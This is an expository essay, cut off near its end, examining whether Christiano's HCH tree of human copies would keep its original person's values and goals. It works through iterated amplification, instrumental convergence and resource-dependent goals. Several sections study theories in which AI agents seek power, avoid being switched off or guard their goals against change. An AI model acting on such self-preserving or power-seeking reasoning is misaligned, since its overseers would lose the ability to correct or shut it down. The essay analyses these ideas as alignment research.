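# Do a person's values and goals survive copying into a large computational hierarchy?

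## A hierarchy of human copies and the claim that it keeps its original's goals

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want from them. This is difficult largely because nobody knows how to write down what people want in a form that a training procedure can use. One response is to choose a person with sound judgement and take as the target whatever that person would conclude with far more time and help. "Humans Consulting HCH" (HCH) is an attempt to define such a target exactly. It is an imaginary tree of copies of one person, in which every copy can ask further copies questions and use their answers. Nobody could build the full tree, but some proposals for training AI systems are designed to approximate it.

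The person does all the reasoning in the tree, so it seems that the tree as a whole should want what the person wants. David Udell, then a PhD student in philosophy, made this claim very confidently in a 2022 paper. A reader replied that he had conflated a person's values with their goals, and that only the values had a reasonable chance of carrying over. The disagreement matters because people would use such a system to answer questions that no unaided person could answer, so its answers would be hard to check.

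### How the tree works

In *Humans consulting HCH* (January 2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name HCH, a recursive acronym suggested by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, likewise contains itself, since it stands for "humans consulting HCH". The copies form a tree. H stands for the original person, and each copy is a node in the tree, with its own question and limited time.

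Udell illustrated the arrangement with a story. A researcher walks into the back wing of a single-storey university building, and the door locks behind him for several hours. A question arrives by pneumatic tube. He has a library, a computer without an internet connection, and a second tube. When he sends a question down the second tube, an answer comes back at once in his own handwriting, because the building has made a copy of him in a copy of the room. Hours pass for the copy while no time passes for the sender, and the copy has a tube of his own for sending questions. To someone in the lobby, the researcher comes out the moment he goes in, holding an answer that may contain many careers' worth of work.

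Suppose the question is whether a town should replace its lead water pipes within ten years. The copy at the top splits this into smaller questions for other copies, such as how much harm the pipes do, what replacing them would cost, and whether treating the water would work as well. The copy who receives the question about cost splits it again. Near the bottom, a copy gets a question small enough to answer from a table on the shelf. The answers then go back up, and each copy combines the ones he asked for into an answer to his own question.

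The same thing can be put level by level. Write $A_0(q)$ for the answer H gives to question $q$ on his own, and $A_n(q)$ for the answer he gives when he may consult $A_{n-1}$ as often as his time allows. HCH is then the limit

$$\mathrm{HCH}(q) = \lim_{n\to\infty} A_n(q).$$

For some conceivable people, the limit does not exist. For example, if a contrarian always reversed his copy's answer, the final answer would alternate between yes and no as the tree got deeper. The definition assumes that H is cooperative and reasonable, in which case the answers presumably converge.

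Finite trees get big quickly. If each node asks ten subquestions and there are five levels below the top, the number of copies is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + 10^3 + 10^4 + 10^5 = 111{,}111.$$

At one hour each, that makes 111,111 hours, or about 55 working years of 2,000 hours, which is longer than a career. Copies on the same level can work at the same time, so the whole tree could finish in roughly six hours. A sixth level would bring the total to 1,111,111 copies and about 555 working years. No copy thinks for more than an hour, however, and nine in ten are on the bottom level and consult nobody. The copy at the top still has only one hour, and it has ten answers to read in that time.

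Christiano's original version is now called weak HCH. In it, a node sends a copy a question, gets an answer, and has no further contact with that copy. Christiano later described strong HCH, in which nodes exchange longer messages and can consult the same copy repeatedly. The clearest account of the mechanics is *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on splitting reasoning into small parts. The paper separates creating a copy from talking to him. H first gets a pointer, a label such as @1, to a copy who has not yet received any messages. When H sends a message to @1, he gets back a reply and a new pointer, @2, to that copy as he is after the exchange. H can continue the conversation from @2, or return to @1 and try a different question on the copy as he was before the conversation. He can also include a pointer in a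 message, so that another node can question the copy who worked something out instead of relying on a summary.

Ought lists as one issue with this scheme that humans are not functional data structures. A real person cannot return to the state he was in before a conversation, but a perfect imitation in an imaginary tree can. In weak HCH, every copy starts from the same state and sees almost nothing except his own question, whereas in strong HCH a copy can build up a history that other copies lack.

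H could also be a group, and a working version would more likely use several researchers with software, a rulebook and people outside the group to consult. The reader who replied to Udell suggested taking the letter to mean "human process". The single person is still the better case to think about, because a problem that arises for him can be too easy to dismiss when one imagines a well-run institute.

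### Why anyone wanted such a definition

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, while acknowledging that it had plenty of problems. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, a slightly different version of the text, uses the more modest word "model" here, which is perhaps better, since a model can fit badly.

Enlightened judgement here means something like what a person would think about a question after considering it properly, from many sides, until further reflection stopped changing the answer. Nobody has ever observed such a judgement, so a definition can only be checked against intuitions about what it should be like. Another definition, coherent extrapolated volition, is what someone would want if they had all the facts, had considered all the options and knew their own biases, but it doesn't specify how to work this out. HCH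 specifies a procedure, with a person, a question, a time limit and a rule about whom the person may ask. In an earlier sketch, Christiano imagined spending a few days on a question with access to an oracle that would report his own considered judgement on any other question. The HCH tree describes how such an oracle would get its answers.

If HCH defines a person's enlightened judgement, it agrees with that judgement by definition. Asking whether the tree keeps the person's values is therefore meaningful only if those values exist independently of the tree. Udell and his critic both compare the tree with the person as he is outside it, a comparison that could show either agreement or disagreement.

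HCH also has a more practical role as the limit that a training method, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), would approach if it could run forever. IDA starts with a model that has learned to answer questions the way H answers them alone. In the amplification step, H gets many copies of this model as assistants, splits a hard question among them and combines their answers. Together they can answer more than either could alone, but the team is slow and expensive. Distillation then trains one faster model to imitate the whole team. H gets copies of the new model as assistants, and the cycle repeats. If every round of training worked perfectly, the first model would reproduce $A_0$, the next $A_1$, and so on towards HCH.

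AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, improved by alternating two similar steps. It searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its network first suggested (amplification), then trained the network on the results so that it would suggest those better moves without the search (distillation). The comparison helps explain the mechanics but is a little misleading about how results are judged, because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas the only standard in HCH is H's judgement.

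Each distillation loses something in practice. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which the forum user zhukeepa wrote and Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, says the new model should be stronger than the old one but much weaker than the amplified team, and compares this to taking two steps forward and one step back. Christiano's plan also included reinforcement learning and checks on how a model had reached its answers, though according to the FAQ people commonly think it relies on imitation alone. He expected most of the assurance of alignment to come from those other parts. Only experiments can show whether a trained model takes on the values of the team it imitates, but Udell's claim is about the tree itself, and one can argue about that without training a model.

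Christiano also defined three versions that one could in principle build, each replacing the perfect imitator with something else. In the first, a prediction algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. In the second, a reinforcement learner produces whatever answer a human would rate highest, where the human has the learner's help with the rating. In the third, traders in a market bet on what the human will say after consulting the market. Christiano warned that the prediction version is quite different from asking an algorithm to predict HCH directly. Direct prediction would generally be more accurate, but the recursive version is easier to implement. One could build up the recursive version one training process at a time, as a comment under the post explains, but never reach its limit, which would take infinitely many training processes.

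Christiano wrote that it was unclear whether these buildable versions would continue to reflect the human's judgement. A more guarded Hugh, who declines strange questions or distrusts clever answers, gets a less capable system that is more likely to reflect his interests. Christiano did not claim to know whether a prudent human could get a system that was both capable and faithful to his interests. Even his best case depended on the human being "suitably prudent and wise". The FAQ also lists as an open question how to make aligned agents more capable by combining them without introducing misaligned behaviour.

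### Terminal values and instrumental goals

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something they want because they expect it to get them something else. For example, a woman might save up for a car so that she can visit her father on the other side of the county. Seeing her father is a terminal value, or close to one, and the car and the savings are instrumental goals. If a bus line opens, she may give up on the car without caring any less about her father.

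Udell recognizes this distinction in *David Udell's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes on the web forum LessWrong, where he complains about people who act as if acquiring money were a terminal goal. He asks what they would do if money were no issue and they had plenty of time, and reports that they usually respond with a blank stare. It is a good question because the answer shows which wants remain when a shortage is removed. HCH also removes a shortage, that of thinking time, so it would probably sort H's wants in much the same way and leave some of his goals without a purpose.

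### "His, and our, goals"

Udell's paper, listed in LessWrong's *Humans consulting HCH* index as *HCH and Adversarial Questions*, dates from early 2022. He calls the original the "exemplar" and wrote that if the people in charge choose the exemplar carefully, "we can be sure HCH will share his, and our, goals". He concluded that if the exemplar would not deliberately manipulate or mislead them, an HCH modelled on him won't either. He also expected HCH to put in an honest day's work on the question, return an answer and stop, as a conscientious person does. These claims all rest on the argument that a system that reproduces the exemplar's way of answering questions will reproduce his answers about values as well as his answers about chemistry.

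Udell's word "sure" describes the tree before anything has gone wrong in it. His paper is mainly about questions that could turn parts of the tree against the rest, such as a text containing a sound proof that whoever reads it will be tortured forever unless they reply in a particular way. He thought this was a real problem and proposed changes to the tree's structure to deal with it. He therefore held that HCH starts out with the right goals but might lose them. His critic thought that one form of this problem had already occurred before any such question arrived.

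The critic was very probably Joe Collman, who had earlier published a closely related argument about debate, a neighbouring proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He raised three objections to Udell's sentence:

- Values might carry over, but goals will not. Instrumental goals depend on the resources available, and an H inside the tree has radically different computational resources from the same human outside it.
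- "Sure" is too strong even for values, about which one could be "somewhat confident at best".
- The exemplar's values will differ in some respects from everyone else's, so an HCH that shared his would not in general share "ours".

Udell did not defend the wording in his reply. He said he had been thinking of HCH as a first research assistant. In his view, a meek hierarchy that works on whatever it receives would be good enough for that role, and it could later help develop a better system.

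The easiest of these points to grant is that the exemplar's values differ from ours. The phrase "his, and our" contains two claims, and copying H accurately cannot support the one about other people. Careful selection narrows the gap, and for a question about catalysts the gap hardly matters. But Udell hoped to give HCH whatever remained of the alignment problem, and thought it could answer philosophical questions too. He would have kept it away from politics, where he thinks people reason hopelessly badly, but that would only make the difference show less often, without reducing it.

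The critic gave no separate argument against the word "sure", and he hardly needed one, because Christiano had been much less certain than that. By definition, a perfect copy has H's values at the moment of copying. Any doubt has to be about what the copy reads and thinks in the next hour, or about what happens when thousands of such hours are combined into one answer.

The most interesting objection, the one about resources, still applies if Udell meant terminal values all along, as he may well have, since he wrote of "interests" and "ends" as well as "goals". The consequence he drew was about manipulation, and people nearly always manipulate others as a means of getting or preventing something. So even a firm guarantee that H's terminal values survive would leave open whether H, with 111,111 copies at work on a problem, might find a reason to mislead that he never had at his own desk. To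 rule that out, Udell would need the instrumental goals to survive too, or an exemplar who values honesty for its own sake and would not trade it away.

The critic also claimed more than his premise supports when he wrote, "Preservation of goals will not happen". If instrumental goals depend on resources, they can change when resources change, and with a change this large some of them almost certainly will, but not necessarily all. The woman with the car, for example, might have wanted a driving licence whether or not the bus ran.

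## Why instrumental goals depend on available resources

The critic took it as a premise that instrumental goals depend on resources, and Udell did not dispute it. The premise is easy to derive. Suppose a utility function $U$ records how much an agent wants each outcome, and let $R$ be the agent's resources, meaning whatever widens the set of plans it can carry out, such as time, money, computation or information. Call that set of plans $A(R)$. If the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, the value it can expect is

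$$V(R) = \max_{a \in A(R)} \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The agent's instrumental goals are the steps of the plan it picks. When $R$ grows, $A(R)$ expands to include plans that the agent could not carry out before. If one of them is better than the current plan, the agent switches to it, so its instrumental goals change even though $U$ has not. Otherwise, its instrumental goals stay the same.

By this definition, $V(R)$ never falls as $R$ grows, since the agent can always leave the extra resources unused. This assumes that having more options has no drawbacks. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), points out that more options take longer to consider, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment. The extra time would matter to a copy who has one hour to get through ten answers.

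### What an extra hour is worth

The marginal value of a resource, $dV/dR$, is the amount by which a little more of it improves the best available plan. Suppose $R$ counts hours and $V(R) = \log(1+R)$. The marginal value is then $1/(1+R)$, which is $1/11$ at 10 hours and $1/111{,}112$ at 111,111 hours, the total for the five-level tree. An extra hour is worth about 10,000 times less to someone with 111,111 hours than to someone with 10. If $V$ is proportional to $R$ instead, every hour is worth the same. Nobody has measured which curve fits a given person, and the answer probably depends on what the person is trying to do.

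Take a researcher who wants a cure for a particular disease. Let $U$ be 1 if she finds it and 0 if she doesn't, so that expected utility is simply her chance of success. With 100 hours, her best plan is to follow a hunch, which has a 10% chance of working. With 111,111 hours, she can test 5,000 compounds at ten hours each, with a 60% chance that one of them works. (These would have to be laboratory hours, which copies thinking in closed rooms can't supply.)

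With 100 hours, testing compounds would have been possible but a bad idea. If each compound has the same independent chance of working, a 60% chance of at least one success in 5,000 means a chance of about 0.018% per compound, so the ten she had time to test would give her about a 0.18% chance. She would have to test about 575 compounds, over 5,750 hours, for testing to be as likely to succeed as the hunch.

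With the larger budget, she no longer needs several of her subgoals. She doesn't have to settle on one idea in the first afternoon, guess which papers she can leave unread, or turn down every request for help to protect her 100 hours. She now has to obtain 5,000 compounds, write a protocol that makes the first test comparable with the last, and keep searchable records. She also has to check false alarms, and there will be about 250 of them if one useless compound in twenty looks promising by chance. Checking them is a much bigger job than her original project. Testing takes 50,000 hours, which leaves her about 244 hours for each false alarm.

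She can still easily spare 100 hours for the hunch. If its chance of success is independent of the tests, this raises her overall chance of finding the cure from 60% to 64%. Her first 100 hours each added a tenth of a percentage point, while the other 111,011 each add about 200 times less on average. She wants the cure exactly as much as before, but the hunch, once her whole plan, is now a small part of it.

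### Goals that might persist at every level of resources

However many hours a person has to work on a goal, she or a colleague must be alive to use them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that some instrumental goals are useful to almost any agent, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2014. Bostrom's list of these convergent instrumental goals consists of self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from making it want fewer, because that would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

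Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* calls a class of policies convergent if, given our beliefs about the world, the best findable policies for at least 90% of utility functions fall within it, though it acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary. This definition compares agents with different values, whereas the question about HCH is what happens when one person's values stay the same and his resources grow. A goal could be convergent in Arbital's sense and still stop being useful to that person as his resources grow. Money, for example, is useful for nearly every purpose, but a person with a great deal of it may have no reason to seek more. Bostrom's formulation is closer to what we need for HCH because, as Gallow quotes it, it covers "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and having more resources is a change of situation.

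Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares gave the idea a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), which divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has put there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent chooses the strategy that leads to the best final state overall, which is the same maximisation as in $V(R)$, written out in more detail.

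Benson-Tilsen and Soares then ask what the agent would do in a region whose state it doesn't care about. The region may offer what they call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that needs some resources but eventually returns them and yields something extra. Solar panels, for instance, take energy to make but later produce more than that. They prove that if a plan leaves the region idle, the agent can add a cheap lunch there without getting a worse result, as long as it uses only resources that the plan wasn't using elsewhere. The agent's indifference to a region therefore doesn't protect the people in it. In this model, the agent trades and cooperates only while that gains it more than taking things by force, and people are not necessarily safe even if it places some value on the state of their region.

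In the model, extra resources have positive value only if the best strategy the agent could hope for includes an action that it can't take without them. Once the agent has enough for that strategy, more resources add nothing, so these results don't imply an endless pursuit of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not meant to be surprising, and that their assumption that the regions are independent is not entirely realistic. They have shown that an intuition is consistent and can be stated exactly, which is useful but is little help in predicting what any particular agent will want.

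Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general kind of result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied agents that move between states and collect rewards, and measured a state's power roughly by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If one branch of possible future states contains the equivalent of everything in another branch, plus additional states, then heading for the larger branch is optimal for most reward functions. An agent that is switched off typically can't reach any further states, so staying on is optimal for most reward functions.

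This theorem applies to optimal policies in environments with the right symmetries, and it does not establish that training produces an agent with an optimal policy. "Most" also means most reward functions, and nobody would choose H by drawing a reward function at random. A particular person might well prefer the smaller branch, as people do when they retire.

### Having a resource and seeking it

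Before testing the convergence thesis, Gallow distinguishes the claim that a resource would be useful from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which the thesis's defenders tend to conflate. He writes that being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology, and developing it would delay the milk.

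HCH complicates this because whoever builds the tree gives the person in it the hours, without his having to pursue them. The drawbacks that keep Gallow from seeking a fortune do not apply to a fortune he already has, and he would surely make different plans if he received one. So instrumental goals can change in the tree even if H would never have tried to get more resources. Whether H would then seek still more is a separate question, and Gallow's point still holds there.

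Gallow's main case tests the convergence thesis with decision theory and does not rest on the difference between having a resource and seeking it. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires with no outcome favoured in advance, and asked what she would choose. She is equally likely to prefer either of two options, but some biases appear when there are three or more.

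One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. If act $A$ leads to world $W$ with probability $P_A(W)$, and Sia's desires for different worlds are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, then her expected utility for $A$ has standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

If an agent's desires are random, the expected value of an act with one certain result has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For an act with four equally likely results, the standard deviation is $\sigma/2$, because good and bad results partly cancel. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. This pattern has no obvious connection with gathering resources. Gallow thinks an agent who improves her own mind might leave more to chance, since she could not foresee what she would choose afterwards.

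Sia is also biased towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose she sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She takes the first prize only if she wants it more than all the later ones, which has a one in ten chance of being true if there are ten prizes. This looks like a preference for keeping options open, which is close to what people mean by power. But Gallow gives a variant in which the safe option ends the game and a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice if she survives. Sia is biased towards the roulette, so a bias towards more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. Gallow supports only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present desires, and claims no more than that it is more likely than not in many decisions.

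A critic objected that none of Gallow's models includes actions like those on Bostrom's list, and that one-off decisions are irrelevant because convergence is about putting oneself in a better position for later. Gallow replied that he meant to prove results about every decision rather than about one model, and that he started with the easy cases before extending the results to sequences of choices. The reply is fair, but a result that holds for every possible decision will tend to be weak when applied to the decisions agents actually face, and in most of those, money and time give agents more options.

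For HCH, the assumption of random desires matters more. It suits Gallow's target, the claim that we can predict a superintelligence without knowing anything about what it wants. But H is a person somebody selected, and his desires are far from random. He presumably wants to stay alive for ordinary human reasons, and he minds lying or stealing in a way that Sia might not. Neither Gallow's results nor Turner's can settle which of his goals will persist, because that depends on what H wants and which plans the tree makes possible.

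In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that no existing account is suitable. Defining $V(R)$ by expected utility assumes one account without defending it. That seems harmless for showing that plans change with resources, since they would on nearly any account of promotion.

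### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its present goals, even though this is the convergent goal one would most expect to persist at every level of resources. In their view, an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has. It can act on the goal while it has it, and it has no duty to pursue the goal once it is no longer its own.

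In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this desire and never finish. She paints on the first day without pressing the button and stops on the second, by which time she no longer wants a blue wall. On the paper's account, she was never irrational.

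The critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because at that moment she wanted the wall to be blue and knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed. Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They accept that people ordinarily shouldn't deprive themselves of the means to their goals, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because nobody can fail at a goal they no longer have. The critic's argument seems stronger, because Marian's goal was about the wall, which stays unpainted if she loses the goal.

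Several commenters traced the disagreement to how an agent judges the future. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_t$ the agent's way of valuing states at that time. (This is a different $V$ from the one above.) An agent that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

judges every later day by the values it has now, at $t_0$, and so has a reason to protect them. If it maximises $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t V_t(s_t)]$ instead, it judges each day by whatever it values on that day, and might happily switch to something easy. Most people are plainly of the first sort about what they care for most. A father would refuse a pill that ended his love for his children, even if he believed that he would be perfectly content afterwards.

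Southan granted in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually rational. He claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving up a goal, and he agreed that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons. The dispute therefore matters much more for predicting unknown minds than for H, who has the usual human attachment to what he cares about.

### Satiable and insatiable values

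Some values are satiable, meaning that beyond a certain level of resources, having more makes no difference to how well their holder can satisfy them. Wanting dinner is satiable, but someone who wants as many people as possible to live in good health can use more resources at least until everyone is healthy.

Many values fall in between, because extra resources can also make success more likely. An agent sent for a quart of milk needs only one quart, but a spare car might raise its chance of getting home with the milk from 99% to 99.9%. In such cases $V(R)$ keeps rising towards a ceiling without ever reaching it. Each extra unit adds so little value that a small drawback is enough to make the agent stop. So whether an agent with modest aims keeps accumulating resources depends partly on whether anything else it cares about is at stake.

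People have values of both sorts, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose H divides his hours between his garden and malaria research, with

$$U = \log(1+x) + 0.01\,y,$$

where $x$ is hours in the garden and $y$ is hours on malaria. An extra hour of gardening is worth $1/(1+x)$ to him, and an extra hour of research always 0.01, so he gardens until the two are equal, at $x = 99$. With 100 hours he spends 99 in the garden and one on malaria. With 111,111 he still spends 99 in the garden, and 111,012 on malaria. Anyone who judged his values by what he did would conclude that a gardener had turned into a fanatic, yet $U$ is the same in both cases. The research mattered to him all along, but at 100 hours it almost never won.

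A person's behaviour under ordinary scarcity is therefore a poor guide to what he would do with far more resources. Those who select H can observe him only under ordinary scarcity, when his satiable values take up most of his time. With far more resources, his insatiable values, if he has any, would decide nearly everything, so a small error in judging them would matter enormously. A large tree would also weaken H's reasons to acquire more resources if his values are mostly satiable, but not if some of them are close to linear.

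It would not help much that H wanted the resources only as a means. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* compares an agent that hoards matter for its own sake with one that gathers matter to make paperclips. Both have to explore, build probes and lay rails to move titanium, and nearly all the mental effort goes into those steps. The paperclip maker also has to check that nothing it does along the way interferes with making paperclips, but there's no reason to think this would make it much worse at gathering matter.

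### Whether there are terminal values to hold fixed

The discussion so far has treated $U$ as definite and fixed while $R$ changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a clear formal version of this assumption in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). His decision system has a list of outcomes and actions, a utility for each outcome, and a probability of each outcome given each action. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia, and the utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so the man gives her penicillin because doing so has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it.

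Yudkowsky insists on distinguishing the utility of outcomes from the expected utility of actions, even though both are numbers. The terminal value is in the utility function, while the instrumental value of penicillin depends entirely on the probabilities. If a man who wanted to save a patient came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her because he still wanted to save her.

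Yudkowsky was writing about changes in belief, and the critic of HCH about changes in resources. In this system, information changes the probabilities, while money or equipment adds to the list of actions. Either can reverse what the man does without changing the utility of his sister's life. A tree that answers questions could change the probabilities by telling him something he didn't know about the drug, and it could add an action by finding a treatment that wasn't on his list.

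An agent's instrumental goals also depend on how much computing power it has. In the simplest form of the system, actions lead straight to outcomes, so there are no instrumental values. They appear only when the world is regular enough for a planner to save effort by first aiming at something that usually leads to what it wants, as getting into the car usually leads to getting to the shop. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans", to be dropped whenever the regularity fails, and notes that nobody who wanted to get into a car would rip off its door with a steam shovel. An agent with more computing power can check where each plan actually leads, so it has less need of such shortcuts. H could therefore lose some of his goals simply because he can think more, even if the actions available to him stay the same.

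Yudkowsky acknowledges that people's goals are less neatly organized than this. English uses the same word "want" for saving a sister and for giving her penicillin, and he doubts that the brain keeps a full record of which wants came from which. Udell tries to recover part of that record by asking what people would do if money were no issue.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo goes further and argues that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. He imagines sorting genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which the organism passes on for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll would look terminal, since they hardly ever change and other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. But they persist because they came early and many later genes came to depend on them, so they are now hard to replace without breaking the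 rest. Ngo thinks human values grow in the same way. A child has a few early wants and finds strategies for satisfying them, the strategies become goals, and those goals give rise to further strategies. What we call a terminal value would then be a goal that has a lot of power over other goals and is hard to replace.

Some such hardening clearly happens. A man who took up running for his health may keep running after his doctor has told him to stop. But as a complete account of how values arise, hardening makes some bad predictions. Plenty of people do a job for decades without growing to love it, and others love something the first time they try it, before it can have served any purpose. The distinction also explains why someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it's healthy will give it up if she learns that it isn't, while someone who likes the taste needs no such belief to keep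 eating it. A defender of the distinction could accept Ngo's history of how values arise and still say that, at any given time, only some goals depend on beliefs about what they lead to.

Another reply is that goals are like the staff of an organisation. The founders hire people to help, who hire more people, and those who stop helping usually lose their jobs. A few become hard to dismiss, and in time the staff may push the founders around. On this view, the distinction is real but imperfectly enforced. The analogy also suggests that a more rational agent would come closer to the formal picture than people do, because founders who could keep the organisation to its original purpose without giving anything up presumably would.

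If Ngo is even partly right, H's goals would change less in HCH than $V(R)$ implies, because a goal that has hardened persists after its original reason is gone. A scientist who has spent twenty years making small grants last may go on rationing her hours when she has 111,111 of them, and a copy of her who works for an hour would have little time to lose the habit. This weakens the critic's flat prediction that goals will not carry over, but it also makes it harder to say what it would mean for values to carry over, because there is no list of them to check. One would have to compare how readily H and the tree give up each goal when it stops serving the others, and honesty could fall anywhere between easily given up and never given up.

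## What changes for a person who can consult thousands of copies

Udell's critic illustrated his point about resources by noting that a person who wouldn't do something might do it if he had a trillion dollars. But a trillion dollars would buy almost anything, whereas HCH gives H a huge amount of his own thinking and very little else. Which of H's instrumental goals change depends on which shortages the extra thinking removes.

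### What the tree supplies and what stays scarce

The table compares an hour at H's own desk with the five-level tree.

| | H at his desk for an hour | The five-level tree |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of thought | 1 | 111,111 |
| Subquestions that copies answer | 0 | 111,110 |
| Longest train of thought in which each step builds on the last | 1 hour | About 6 hours |
| Time available to the person who writes the final answer | 1 hour | 1 hour |
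| Sources of information | Books, the internet, colleagues, anything he can go and look at | The same library in every room |
| Ways to affect the world | Anything he can do in an hour | One written answer |

Copying the room copies the library too, so 111,111 libraries hold no more information than one. The copies can read books that H would never have read, work out what follows from them and run simulations on the computer. They can't find out how much lead is in a particular town's tap water if nobody has written it down. Letting copies request measurements or consult outsiders would help them get such missing information, but adding more copies would not.

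The copy at the top also can't hold any more in his head than he could alone. If each of the ten answers he receives is 1,000 words long and he reads 250 words a minute, he spends 40 of his 60 minutes reading. In the other 20 he has to write the ten questions, compare the answers and write his own. Everything the other 111,110 copies have done reaches him through those 10,000 words, which he has time to read only once.

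### Many short thinkers and one long thinker

Udell describes HCH as equivalent to one researcher who could think arbitrarily fast along arbitrarily many lines. In a forum discussion of this kind of claim, a sceptic saw no reason to expect HCH to resemble a person thinking for a long time. A defender answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. Someone with plenty of time would look at every neighbourhood in every city and judge each one on factors such as safety, walkability and price. Someone with an army of clones could have each clone assess one feature of one neighbourhood, have other clones combine those reports into an overall judgement of each neighbourhood, and then compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

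Suppose there are 200 cities with 25 neighbourhoods each, and 20 features to check in each neighbourhood. That makes 100,000 checks, 5,000 overall judgements and 4,999 comparisons, or about 110,000 one-hour jobs, which is nearly the size of the five-level tree. The search divides well because a clone can look up the crime rate in one neighbourhood without knowing anything about the others.

Other work doesn't divide like that. A mathematician who spends three years on a problem learns which approaches fail and develops a feel for it that she couldn't fully write down. In weak HCH, everything a copy learns in his hour is lost except what he puts in his answer. Adding levels is an inefficient way to get longer trains of thought, since each level adds only an hour to the longest one and makes the bottom row of copies ten times larger.

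H could use a narrower tree instead, in which each copy asks one other copy to carry on from his notes. If 2,000 copies each worked for an hour, they would put in a full working year between them. If each spent 20 minutes of that hour reading his predecessor's notes, about 1,333 hours would be left for new thinking. This would probably work well for a long calculation, but it would work badly for learning Hungarian, because nobody can learn to speak the language by reading notes for 20 minutes.

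Another defender conceded that the equivalence need not be literally true. The argument for safety requires only that a large team of copies of a non-expert be as capable as an expert, which the sceptic found more sensible. Even this weaker claim assumes that hard problems can be split into manageable parts, and one proponent said we don't know whether all will go well.

The weaker claim is easier to believe but less useful to Udell, who trusted the tree's answers because H would have reached the same ones if he could have thought everything through. A team that merely matches an expert may do so by reasoning in ways H never would. There would then be no special reason to regard its answers about what is worth wanting as H's own. Short-lived copies seem particularly unsuited to such questions. One commenter who otherwise defended HCH thought long reflection was among the tasks it suits least,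 unless each copy gets much more than a day, because the copies would have to change significantly along the way.

Language models offer a rough comparison, since a developer can give a trained model more computation for a question without retraining it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines this as using more resources, such as samples, reasoning steps or tool calls, while the model's parameters stay unchanged. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes parallel scaling, in which a model produces many independent answers and a vote or a checker picks one, from sequential scaling, in which it keeps refining its reasoning.

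Repeated attempts and longer reasoning both have diminishing returns. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10,000 attempts to 100,000 helps about as much as going from one to ten. The methods for longer reasoning in *s1* (2025) eventually stopped improving results or ran into other limits, such as how much text a model can process at once. HCH should do better than repeated attempts on a question like the house search, because its 100,000 copies check different things instead of repeating one another's work.

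### When more thinking changes a decision

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program should decide whether to think further or act. A computation $c$ is worth doing if the improvement it can be expected to make to the choice exceeds its cost. If $r$ is the result of the computation, its value is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid r]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - \mathrm{cost}(c).$$

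The term containing $r$ is the value of choosing after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results, and the next term is the value of choosing now.

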